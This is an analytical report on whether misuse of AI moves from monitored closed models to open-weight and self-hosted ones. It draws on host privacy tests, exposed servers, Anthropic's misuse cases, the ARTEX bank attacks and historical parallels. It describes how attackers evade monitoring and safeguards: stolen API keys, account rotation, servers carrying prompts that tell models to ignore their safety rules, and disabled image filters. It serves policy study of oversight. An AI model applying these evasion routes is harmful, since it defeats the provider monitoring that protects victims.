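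Anysphere, the parent company of Cursor, built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a Chinese base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Anysphere disclosed this only after the release. By the committees' account, it became public because an independent developer identified the base model. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reported that a November breach at the inference host Fireworks affected Cursor. That suggests Cursor sent some of its work through Fireworks, but it doesn't establish that Composer 2 ran there.

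These cases help explain why the committees found such use hard to track. A company can download weights without signing a contract or paying the developer, and Airbnb and DoorDash did neither. Their spending appears as ordinary computing bills, which look much the same whichever model is running. Once a company has retrained and renamed a model, its customers may not know which model they are using. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year, a figure with the weaknesses described above.

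Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The two Republican chairmen who led the inquiry want to reduce the use of Chinese AI, which gives them a reason to choose striking examples. But the details come largely from the companies' records and written answers, so they are probably accurate for these three.

The committees worry mostly about dependence on China and flaws in the models. For oversight of misuse, the cases are fairly reassuring. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Anthropic or OpenAI would have learned little about dangerous people by processing Airbnb's support calls. Cursor matters more because a coding tool can help write malware, and Anysphere and whoever runs its model are now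 responsible for noticing such misuse.

### What hosts do with prompts

Large API providers publish counts of the accounts they ban, but much of the recent evidence about hosts comes from a test of whether they keep customers' prompts private. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes how Dragos, a security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake set of login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone visited the address or tried the keys, Dragos could tell which prompt had contained them.

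At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and all three learned about it from Dragos. At one, an intruder took every request Dragos had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. anoni.net's Chinese edition adds that some of the requests stolen from the other two were labeled "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. That policy offers little protection against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive.

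A company that doesn't notice someone copying its traffic probably isn't checking it closely for misuse either, although detecting intruders and detecting abusive customers are different tasks.

Customers can also limit how much hosts record. By default, OpenRouter allows hosts that may keep data, but a customer can change one setting to use only hosts that promise to keep none. Such a host can still screen requests as they arrive, but like an API provider without records, it can't search past use for patterns of misuse.

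The test also revealed that monitoring by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had broken the company's privacy promises. MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security system had been extracting web addresses from some requests that other companies forwarded to it. The system stored the addresses in a security log and automatically visited some of them, including addresses from requests labelled zero retention. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. It switched the system off for the affected routes and deleted the addresses from the log. Customers who had paid for privacy had good reason to object, but the change means that MiniMax now checks those requests less than before.

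A request can pass through several companies on its way to a model. Atlas Cloud, for example, resells MiniMax's models, so a prompt might travel from an app to OpenRouter, then to Atlas Cloud and then to MiniMax. Dragos found that each company in such a chain can read the whole prompt and the whole answer. But MiniMax may know only that the request came from Atlas Cloud, and Atlas Cloud may know only that it came from OpenRouter. MiniMax can refuse a request for malware, but it has to ask its resellers to find out who sent it.

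Dragos also tested a much less orderly resale marketplace, which gives each request to the lowest bidder and where sellers can open the request logs and keep what they find. The sellers it traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to Dragos's test servers. Dragos didn't name the marketplace or connect it to OpenRouter. Sellers like these can read every request they handle, but they can't be relied on to report a crime.

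OpenRouter responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one host). Some of these removals were precautionary, as OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains. The hosts must pass a check to regain the label, and OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing them. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that several hosts, including Atlas Cloud, Novita, Phala and Together, had published statements about incidents, and that Together disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July. Some affected hosts had not published a notice.

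A marketplace can enforce rules on hosts because they depend on it for customers. OpenRouter used that power to protect customers from careless hosts. It could also require hosts to screen for misuse, but it would have less commercial reason to, since many of its customers want more privacy and few are asking for more monitoring.

### Small models and exposed servers

Small models can run on an ordinary laptop instead of in a data centre. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter, and free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can run it without sending anything over the internet.

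A growing middle range of hardware falls between laptops and data centres. Volunteers published compressed versions of GLM-5.3 within about a week of its release, and one set had 74,544 downloads by 2 September. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950 and has 128 GB of memory. Four of them would cost about $28,000 and together have enough memory to run GLM-5.3 compressed to 4 bits, though slowly. A small criminal group could afford that. Dragos thinks that, for most teams, only the most sensitive work justifies self-hosting.

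Researchers can observe a little of this use because some owners leave their servers open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone connect without a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were short-lived, and more than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 accounted for three quarters of all sightings.

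Other counts vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). That one-day count can't be compared directly with a total gathered over ten months. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login. Mysterium sells privacy software, so it benefits when people worry about exposure. Censys (2026) found that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown by 63% in nine months. None of these scans can detect a properly configured server, so they can't be used to estimate the total amount of self-hosting.

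On the servers in the SentinelLABS study, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, followed closely by smaller ones. Models of these sizes are far weaker than GLM-5.3. But nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, which may let a model run code or reach other systems. At least 201 servers had a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that servers exposed.

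About a third of the servers were in data centres run by the largest cloud companies, which can switch them off. Another third were on telephone-company and home networks, where often only the owner can switch them off. Between 16% and 19%, depending on the method, were on networks the researchers couldn't classify.

Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 54.8%. The signs were in the lists of installed models, and 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare internet address instead of a normal repository. These traces show that outsiders had changed something on the servers, but not what anyone asked the models to do. When an outsider uses such a server, the owner pays for the electricity, and an investigator who traces the activity will reach the owner first.

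## Whether misuse moves to unmonitored models

Figures on model use mostly reflect ordinary customers, because skilled attackers are too few to change the totals. Suppose a million people use AI and 100 of them are skilled attackers. If cheaper rivals reduce the closed providers' share of users from 80% to 50%, all 100 attackers may be among those who stay. If only the attackers left for self-hosted models, the closed providers' share would fall by just 0.01 percentage points.

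Someone who expects a ban has more reason than an ordinary customer to switch to an unmonitored model, but also wants the strongest model and the easiest setup. The choice depends partly on the consequences of a ban. A ban is only a nuisance to a user who can return the same day with a new or stolen account, but there is much more reason to avoid a provider that can link the account to a name and give that name to the police.

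### Attackers who stayed with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is good evidence that many attackers kept using monitored models. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. The users included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda offices. They were using Claude, although they could have downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro from April or GLM-5.2 from June.

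Some were criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. They used Claude to look for exposed login details, break into companies and sort through the data they stole. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned the accounts, added measures to catch the same people if they returned, and worked with authorities and victims. But the criminals had also stolen API keys (codes that let software use a customer's account) from companies they broke into, and they used one of those keys to run attacks for about three weeks.

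In the second case, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The person told Claude to insert pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and make the result read like the work of local journalists. Anthropic links the person to an influence unit that Russian foreign intelligence is thought to control. Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that might have led security forces to act against them, but it did much of the other work. Anthropic looked into the operation only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. It then removed the account and built automatic detection for similar operations.

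Other users went to a lot of trouble to keep using Claude. Iranian propaganda offices disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Someone in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts. A French-speaking activist hacked political parties for a month using only stolen keys, and a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. People who thought a downloaded model was just as good probably wouldn't have bothered. But stolen keys have other advantages, since the victim pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name.

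Anthropic can still check the requests of a banned user who switches to a stolen account, so that user hasn't moved to an unmonitored model. But the option to switch makes a ban less of a reason to leave Anthropic's models.

Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards, which probably helped. However, Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months. Its classifiers also sent blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an attacker had little to gain from choosing Fable. We can't tell whether people whose requests were blocked gave up, went back to Opus or downloaded GLM-5.2.

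Attackers can also use more than one model. OpenAI has warned that one actor may use several at different stages of its work, and the French-speaking activist's software compared findings from different AI models. In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described malware that the Russian hacking group APT28 had used against Ukraine. The malware prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's hosted service to generate its commands. The people in Anthropic's cases may therefore have used other models as well as Claude.

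### Forum talk and a North Korean server

Criminals showed interest in GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios, for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon said attackers who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen API keys from other criminals could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2.

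Anyone who self-hosts a model can remove its safeguards. Some forum members were still arguing with the model's refusals, which suggests that they were using it as released, perhaps through a host. Forum talk is also poor evidence of successful attacks. Baker thought that much of the AI-written malware seen so far wasn't very good, and that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions.

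The evidence of self-hosting is firmer for Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group. Genians, a South Korean security company, spent months analysing logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers, and found traces of three programs for running models locally. One, Ollama, had created the key files it generates when someone first starts it. Another had a database of the kind it builds when a user connects documents for a model to search.

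Genians judged that the group was still learning. The servers held saved copies of Korean-language blog tutorials, and there was no sign that anyone had trained a model. The group had also collected software for calling OpenAI's and Microsoft's commercial services, so it had not given up on closed models. There is also no sign that a provider's refusal drove it to self-hosting. A spy agency has good reason to keep stolen documents off outside companies' servers, whatever their rules are.

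### The South Korean bank breaches

The best-known attack involving Chinese models came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 people affected and Shinhan Bank about 25,000, while Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, gives only 119 for KB Kookmin Bank and 89 for Hana Bank.

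CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026) reported that police had opened a full investigation. On 6 October President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. The next day the American security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which traced the campaign to particular servers. The attacker had used ARTEX, an openly available Chinese program in which AI agents search a system for weaknesses and try to break in. Companies can use such programs to test their own defences.

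ARTEX needs an AI model to direct it. In this campaign it mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. CrowdStrike learned much of this from folders that the attacker had left open to the internet. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike concluded with only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and that it did not name a known group.

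Coker and others also reported that the attacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data. The model may not have been Claude, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models and sometimes did in this case. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that its source, a BleepingComputer report, does not specify which model answered in the remaining sessions. Anthropic may have received some of the attacker's requests or none.

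The case shows that an attacker can do serious damage without relying mainly on the big American providers. It is weaker evidence of a move to unmonitored models. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so the reseller and whoever ran the model could presumably have read the requests. Grok is a closed model, so its developer could have refused to serve the attacker. We don't know whether any provider had refused the attacker before. The attacker may have picked DeepSeek because it was cheap, or because it worked well with ARTEX.

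Price may matter a great deal to attackers who run agents at large scale. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 29 October 2026) describes a second campaign, in which a group linked to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. In one intrusion, planning alone took about 1.4 billion input tokens. At list prices, that much input would cost $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 and $1,960 on GLM-5.3, though discounts for repeated text could lower both figures. Attackers with bills like these have the same reason as any business to choose a cheaper model, even if no provider bans them.

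According to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), ARTEX's developer withdrew the public code on 8 October and promised no more public versions, saying the program was meant for security testing. But other people already had copies, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Researchers later counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

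The withdrawal failed to stop the program from spreading, but the bank attacks had just made the program famous, so we can't conclude that the withdrawal backfired. The Hacker News adds that many of the panels belong to security researchers, and that a panel is counted twice if it moves to a new internet address. The count also doesn't show which model each panel was using.

### Who gets caught

These cases show that some serious attackers use open-weight models and others still use closed ones. We can't infer the proportions from them, because the two kinds of misuse are discovered so differently. A closed provider looks for misuse among its own customers every day, as Anthropic did in its study of 832 banned accounts. Misuse of a self-hosted model usually becomes known only if someone investigates an attack and manages to read the attacker's files.

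Suppose there are 1,000 malicious operations, 600 on closed models and 400 on self-hosted ones. Providers catch 30% of the first group, and investigators identify the model behind 2% of the second. The public record contains 180 closed-model cases and 8 self-hosted ones, so closed models account for 96% of known cases. If 200 operations move from closed models to self-hosted ones, the record contains 120 closed-model cases and 12 self-hosted ones. The closed models' share of known cases falls only to 91%, even though a third of their misuse has moved to models that no provider monitors. Providers might even take the fall from 180 cases to 120 as a sign that their safeguards were working.

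Records of which model an attacker used are sometimes wrong. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One such request came from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and it included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. If Anthropic is right, that user chose a Chinese service, but an American company could monitor the request. Conversely, one criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access that actually ran on a different model.

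Public databases can add errors of their own. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers Kimsuky's local tools but gives GPT-4 as an example of the models used. One of the three programs Genians found, GPT4All, runs open models on the user's own machine. If "GPT-4" was a mistake for GPT4All, the entry records a self-hosted model as one of OpenAI's closed models.

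### What would measure displacement

Better data would come from several places, and much of it could be collected without reading ordinary users' requests.

| Data | Who could collect it | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model and host behind a random sample of attacks | Police, regulators and firms that investigate breaches | How misuse divides between monitored and unmonitored routes |
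| Where banned users turn up next | API providers and hosts that share technical traces | How many return, switch or stop |
| Bans and refusals at inference hosts | Hosts and marketplaces | How much misuse of open-weight models companies still catch |
| Models found on seized criminal servers over time | Police and security firms | Whether attackers move after a crackdown or a new release |

The sample would have to be random, because security companies tend to publish the attacks they find most striking. Investigators would also have to record "unknown" when they can't identify the model, instead of dropping the case.

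Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether refusals push misuse onto self-hosted models. Suppose a provider tightens its rules on hacking but leaves its rules on fraud alone. If hackers then turn up more often on self-hosted models and fraudsters don't, the new rules are a likely cause. If both groups turn up more often, a cheaper or better open-weight model is a more plausible explanation.

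When a closed model refuses to help attackers, it prevents 1 − dq of the harm they would have done with it, where d is the share who carry on with another model and q is the harm they do with that model as a fraction of what they would have done with the closed one. If 60% carry on and do half as much harm, the refusal prevents 70% of the harm. If open-weight models improve until q is 0.9 and d stays the same, it prevents 46%. Cheap hosting raises d by making it easier to switch, and a shorter capability lag between open and closed models raises q. Nobody currently has good estimates of either number.

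The formula covers only refusals. A provider that watches an attacker for a week before banning the account may also learn enough to warn victims, and that benefit disappears when the attacker moves to a self-hosted model.

### Does only the added risk count?

People who defend open-weight releases often argue that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds over existing tools. If criminals can already do something with ordinary hacking software or an older model, publishing one more model changes little. Closed providers can use the same argument against strict safeguards. Anthropic did so in June, when it pointed out that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the US government.

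The September cases give some support to this view. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software, all of which were common long before language models.

But in the same cases, AI made old techniques much less work to use, so new techniques are the wrong thing to look for. In one ShinyHunters case, agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 access tokens (digital passes that let software into an account) from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Even if every step is familiar, an attack that once needed a skilled team can do more harm when one person can run it against dozens of targets.

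The estimated risk of a new open-weight model also depends on the baseline. If each model is compared only with the one before it, each may seem to add very little. Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points. Few people would block a release over three points, but ten such releases would raise the chance by 30 points.

The baseline should also include the chance of getting caught. "Claude can already do this" is a weak defence of publishing an equally capable model, because Anthropic can ban a Claude user and report them to the police. The availability of GLM-5.3 only partly excuses a closed provider for relaxing its rules, because some of the people the provider would otherwise refuse would never get GLM-5.3 working, and others would use it badly.

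With those corrections, the added-risk test is a sensible way to judge a single decision. It works better for a closed provider's safeguards than for a release of weights, because the provider can tighten its rules if it misjudged the risk. A developer who publishes weights has to guess how much they will help attackers later, once other people have built better tools around them. ARTEX made existing models more useful to attackers without changing their weights, and a test on the day of release would have missed that.

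## Past cases in which substitutes broke a control point

Small groups of suppliers have lost control over other technologies because people found copies or substitutes elsewhere. This happened with strong encryption, shared music, home-made guns and AI image generators. Control broke in all four cases, so we can't infer from them how often that happens, and some control points have survived similar pressure. But the cases show what authorities tried and where oversight reappeared.

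### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, almost all its users were military, and US law classed it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a company selling an encryption product abroad needed a licence for that product and that customer. The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, although no law restricted it there. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market cost extra, so many companies sold the weaker export version to everyone.

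In 1992 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quick export approval for certain products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as much work to break. The same computer would have needed over 5,000 years.

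By then a much stronger substitute was available for free. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program for encrypting files and email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann claimed to share it only with Americans, but it quickly spread abroad. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, though it still claimed the right to control the same code in electronic form.

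The government also offered a substitute of its own. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while two federal agencies each kept half of every chip's key. The agencies would release both halves to police who had legal authorization. Nobody had to use Clipper, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of 320 public comments supported it. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, then showed in 1994 that a user could keep Clipper's encryption and block the government's access.

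The government then loosened the export rules in steps. In 1996 it moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less severe controls. In 1998 it allowed exports with 56-bit keys and stopped requiring exporters to plan a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A count in June 1999 found over 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, with quality on average comparable to that of American products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the rules of January 2000 allowed exports with keys of any length to most customers outside terrorist countries, after a technical review.

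PGP was only one cause of this. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed about a dozen people involved in the policy, conclude that the government abandoned its key-storage plans mainly because industry warned of lost growth abroad. Diffie and Landau also emphasize the internet and open-source software, because rules written for a packaged product from one accountable manufacturer worked badly on programs written by volunteers in many countries. Their account is partly that of a participant, since Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, on which PGP relied, and campaigned against Clipper. The explanations are compatible, because free and foreign products let American companies argue that the controls cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. American AI companies can make the same argument about restrictions on their models whenever a Chinese open-weight model is nearly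 as good.

The police lost little access at first. Encryption was still hardly an issue for wiretaps in 2010, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. In 2015, American investigators encountered it in only 13 of 4,148 court-authorized wiretaps (0.3%) (The Intercept, 2016). The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 525 wiretaps with encryption out of 1,735 (30%), and investigators could not read the messages in 486 of them. The true share may be higher, because prosecutors filed no report on 329 of the 1,735. Police may also have stopped applying for wiretaps that they expected to be useless.

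Anyone with enough interest could have used PGP throughout the 1990s, but most people started encrypting their messages only when large companies built encryption into apps they already used, as WhatsApp did for all its users in 2016. Similarly, most AI use may escape monitoring only once popular products run open-weight models where nobody checks the requests.

Investigators turned to other sources of information. Records of who contacts whom can be valuable even when the messages are unreadable, and Diffie and Landau describe how al-Qaeda members' use of "anonymous" mobile phones led to arrests. Police also sought access to devices. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* recounts how the FBI tried to make Apple unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting.

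Large companies' default settings have also become a control point. Britain served Apple with a secret notice requiring it to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. The government later narrowed the demand to users in the UK, and Apple is fighting that version too (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the notice existed, and in 2027 it will consider whether the notice was lawful (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). People in Britain can still download other encryption software, but most iCloud users probably won't.

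The old export controls on encryption did some harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many devices and websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. An attacker could force a connection to use one of these keys, break it within hours and steal passwords.

The encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer and protected messages at least as well as commercial products did. A well-designed encryption program with long keys can also stay secure for many years. The best open-weight models need a server and fall behind closed ones within months, so a control that only delays access is more useful for language models than it was for encryption. But models spread more easily in one respect, because one person can use a model alone, while two people must both use encryption to exchange secret messages.

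### Music file sharing

Napster, released in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Its servers held the index of who had which song, so one company handled every search. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade group, sued Napster that December.

Network owners had some control too. In early 2000 American universities began blocking Napster because it took up about half of their external internet traffic, according to TechSpot. Some allowed it again after the company changed the program to favour copying between users on the same campus. The universities were protecting their bandwidth, so they had no reason to object once the traffic fell, even though students were still copying music.

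A substitute was available before any court had ruled. In early 2000 the software company Nullsoft briefly released Gnutella, which passes searches from one user's computer to another and so needs no central index. Nullsoft soon withdrew its support, but other programmers figured out how it worked and built their own versions. By 2003 one website listed 14 of them. *Napster Users Flee* (Townley, 2000) reported in July 2000 that many of Napster's 20 million users were already switching to Gnutella and a similar network called Freenet, neither of which had an owner to sue.

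Napster kept growing, reaching 26 million verified users by early 2001. That March, after an appeals court ruling, a judge ordered it to filter copyrighted songs from its index, according to Pew Research Center (2001). To block over 250,000 songs, Napster had to list 1.6 million filenames, more than six per song, because users could get a song past the filter by misspelling its name. Napster shut down its file-sharing service in July 2001.

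Napster's users did not all move elsewhere at once. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* gives weekly audience figures for Americans at home.

| Service | Late May or early June 2001 | Mid-July 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | 4,073,000 | 2,628,000 | −1,445,000 |
| Audiogalaxy | 534,000 | 707,000 | +173,000 |
| iMesh | 262,000 | 331,000 | +69,000 |
| BearShare | 197,000 | 274,000 | +77,000 |
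| KaZaA | 179,000 | 433,000 | +254,000 |

The four rivals gained 573,000 users, equal to 40% of Napster's loss. This is only a rough measure of displacement, because some people used several services, which would make 40% too high, and others used programs that the table leaves out, which would make it too low. Hits Daily Double's *Napster Shares Its User Base* mentions Bodetella, a version of Gnutella with about a million users that May. Still, some people probably stopped sharing files, at least for the summer.

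Successors with an identifiable owner were vulnerable to the same kind of lawsuit. The industry sued Audiogalaxy in May 2002, and by September Audiogalaxy had given up file sharing for Rhapsody, a paid streaming service, according to *Timeline of file sharing*. On decentralized networks, the industry could sue only the users. Townley had called that prohibitively expensive, but from 2003 the record companies sued thousands of people. File sharing continued. By 2011 the industry put its losses over the previous decade at $55 billion, according to IFLA, the international federation of libraries. That figure may be too high, because the industry had an interest in a large number and many people who copied a song would never have bought it.

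Record companies recovered part of their control by licensing music to online services. Apple opened its music store in 2003 and Spotify launched in 2008. A streaming service identifies its customers, records what they play and can remove a song for all of them. People can still copy music outside these services, but many have stopped because a subscription is cheap and more convenient.

AI providers could win customers back in the same way, but doing so would help oversight much less than it helped the record companies. Those companies were losing small sums to millions of people, so they recovered much of their business once most listeners returned. The few people who could do most of the harm with AI may be the least interested in returning. A copied song is also as good as the original and stays that way, unlike a downloaded model.

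### Home-made firearms

US law requires licensed manufacturers to put a serial number on every gun, and licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers and keep records. Police who recover a gun can use the number to trace it to its first retail buyer. Kits let people avoid these controls by buying a nearly finished frame, the part that legally counts as the gun, and completing it at home. Before 2022, many sellers treated these frames as unregulated parts and sold them without serial numbers or background checks.

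The table shows how many home-made guns police recovered and submitted to ATF, the federal firearms agency. These counts come from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, and an earlier count comes from its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2022). The totals for all guns are also from ATF.

| Year | Home-made guns | Earlier count | Traces of all guns | Home-made share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
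| 2017 | 1,629 | 2,552 | 420,225 | 0.4% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 3,960 | – | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 7,517 | – | – |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 10,109 | – | – |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 19,344 | 564,229 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | – | 622,732 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | – | 654,064 | 4.2% |

Recoveries rose twelvefold between 2017 and 2021 in the later series and less than eightfold in the earlier one. ATF attributes the rise partly to police learning to recognize and report these guns. It also thinks police recovered many more that they never submitted. The shares are approximate because the totals include requests from other countries.

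In August 2022 a new federal rule classed certain kits as firearms, so sellers had to be licensed, add serial numbers and run background checks. Recoveries grew by 41% that year but by only 1% in 2023. The 2023 rise came from conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, which ATF includes in the count. Recoveries of these devices nearly doubled, from 2,924 to 5,816, and without them the count fell by 11%.

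The federal rule was probably not the only cause. At least 17 states have their own laws, and cities and campaigners had sued the kit makers. The Trace (2024) reported that recoveries in California had fallen more than 23% from their 2021 peak by 2023, a much steeper drop than for other crime guns. Polymer80, once the largest kit maker, closed in 2024. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, found that police recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Kits sold before the rule are still in circulation, so the rule's full effect will take years to appear.

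Some sellers ignored the rule or worked around it. The Trace (2025) checked 12 online retailers and found at least four still selling kits. The manufacturer Defense Distributed turned to selling a desktop machine that cuts a finished frame from a block of metal. The rule also did very little about guns made on 3D printers, according to NCJA, an association of criminal justice officials. The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) quotes an Everytown official saying that recoveries of printed guns were doubling or tripling each year in some cities, starting from small numbers.

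The Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in March 2025, but in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that restrictions on kits violated the constitutional right to bear arms. The judge cited a colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge's injunction stops the government from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It also covers future members, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), so people may be able to gain protection by joining.

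Where serial numbers can't help, police rely on ordinary investigations of makers and sellers. In Wisconsin, for example, they investigated a convicted felon who was making guns and trading some for methamphetamine. They searched the felon's home in November 2021 and found several 3D printers, gun design files and a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector missed. A court sentenced the felon to 46 months in prison.

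A kit seller resembles an inference host. Both are identifiable companies that make the original control point easy to avoid, and a government can regulate them or shut them down. The figures suggest that this pressure works on people who rely on the seller for convenience, though some will learn to make the product themselves. Owning a 3D printer is closer to self-hosting a model.

Guns are in some ways easier to control than models, because each one has to be built separately and remains as physical evidence that police can count. A copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, and investigators may never see a trace of it. But home gun makers have an advantage over people who self-host models, because a 3D printer costs only a few hundred dollars and an old gun design works as well as it did when it was new.

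### AI image generators

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Users had to go through OpenAI's service, which blocked requests for sexual or violent images and at first admitted people from a waiting list. On 22 August Stability AI published the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion, which had about a billion parameters and ran on the graphics card of a good home computer. Its software included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing a few lines of code.

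Stability AI tried to fix this in the model itself by removing sexual images from the training data for version 2, released that November. Many users kept the first version, which Stability AI could not take back, and trained it further on images of their own choosing. With a few photographs, someone could make a small add-on file that enabled the model to depict a particular person.

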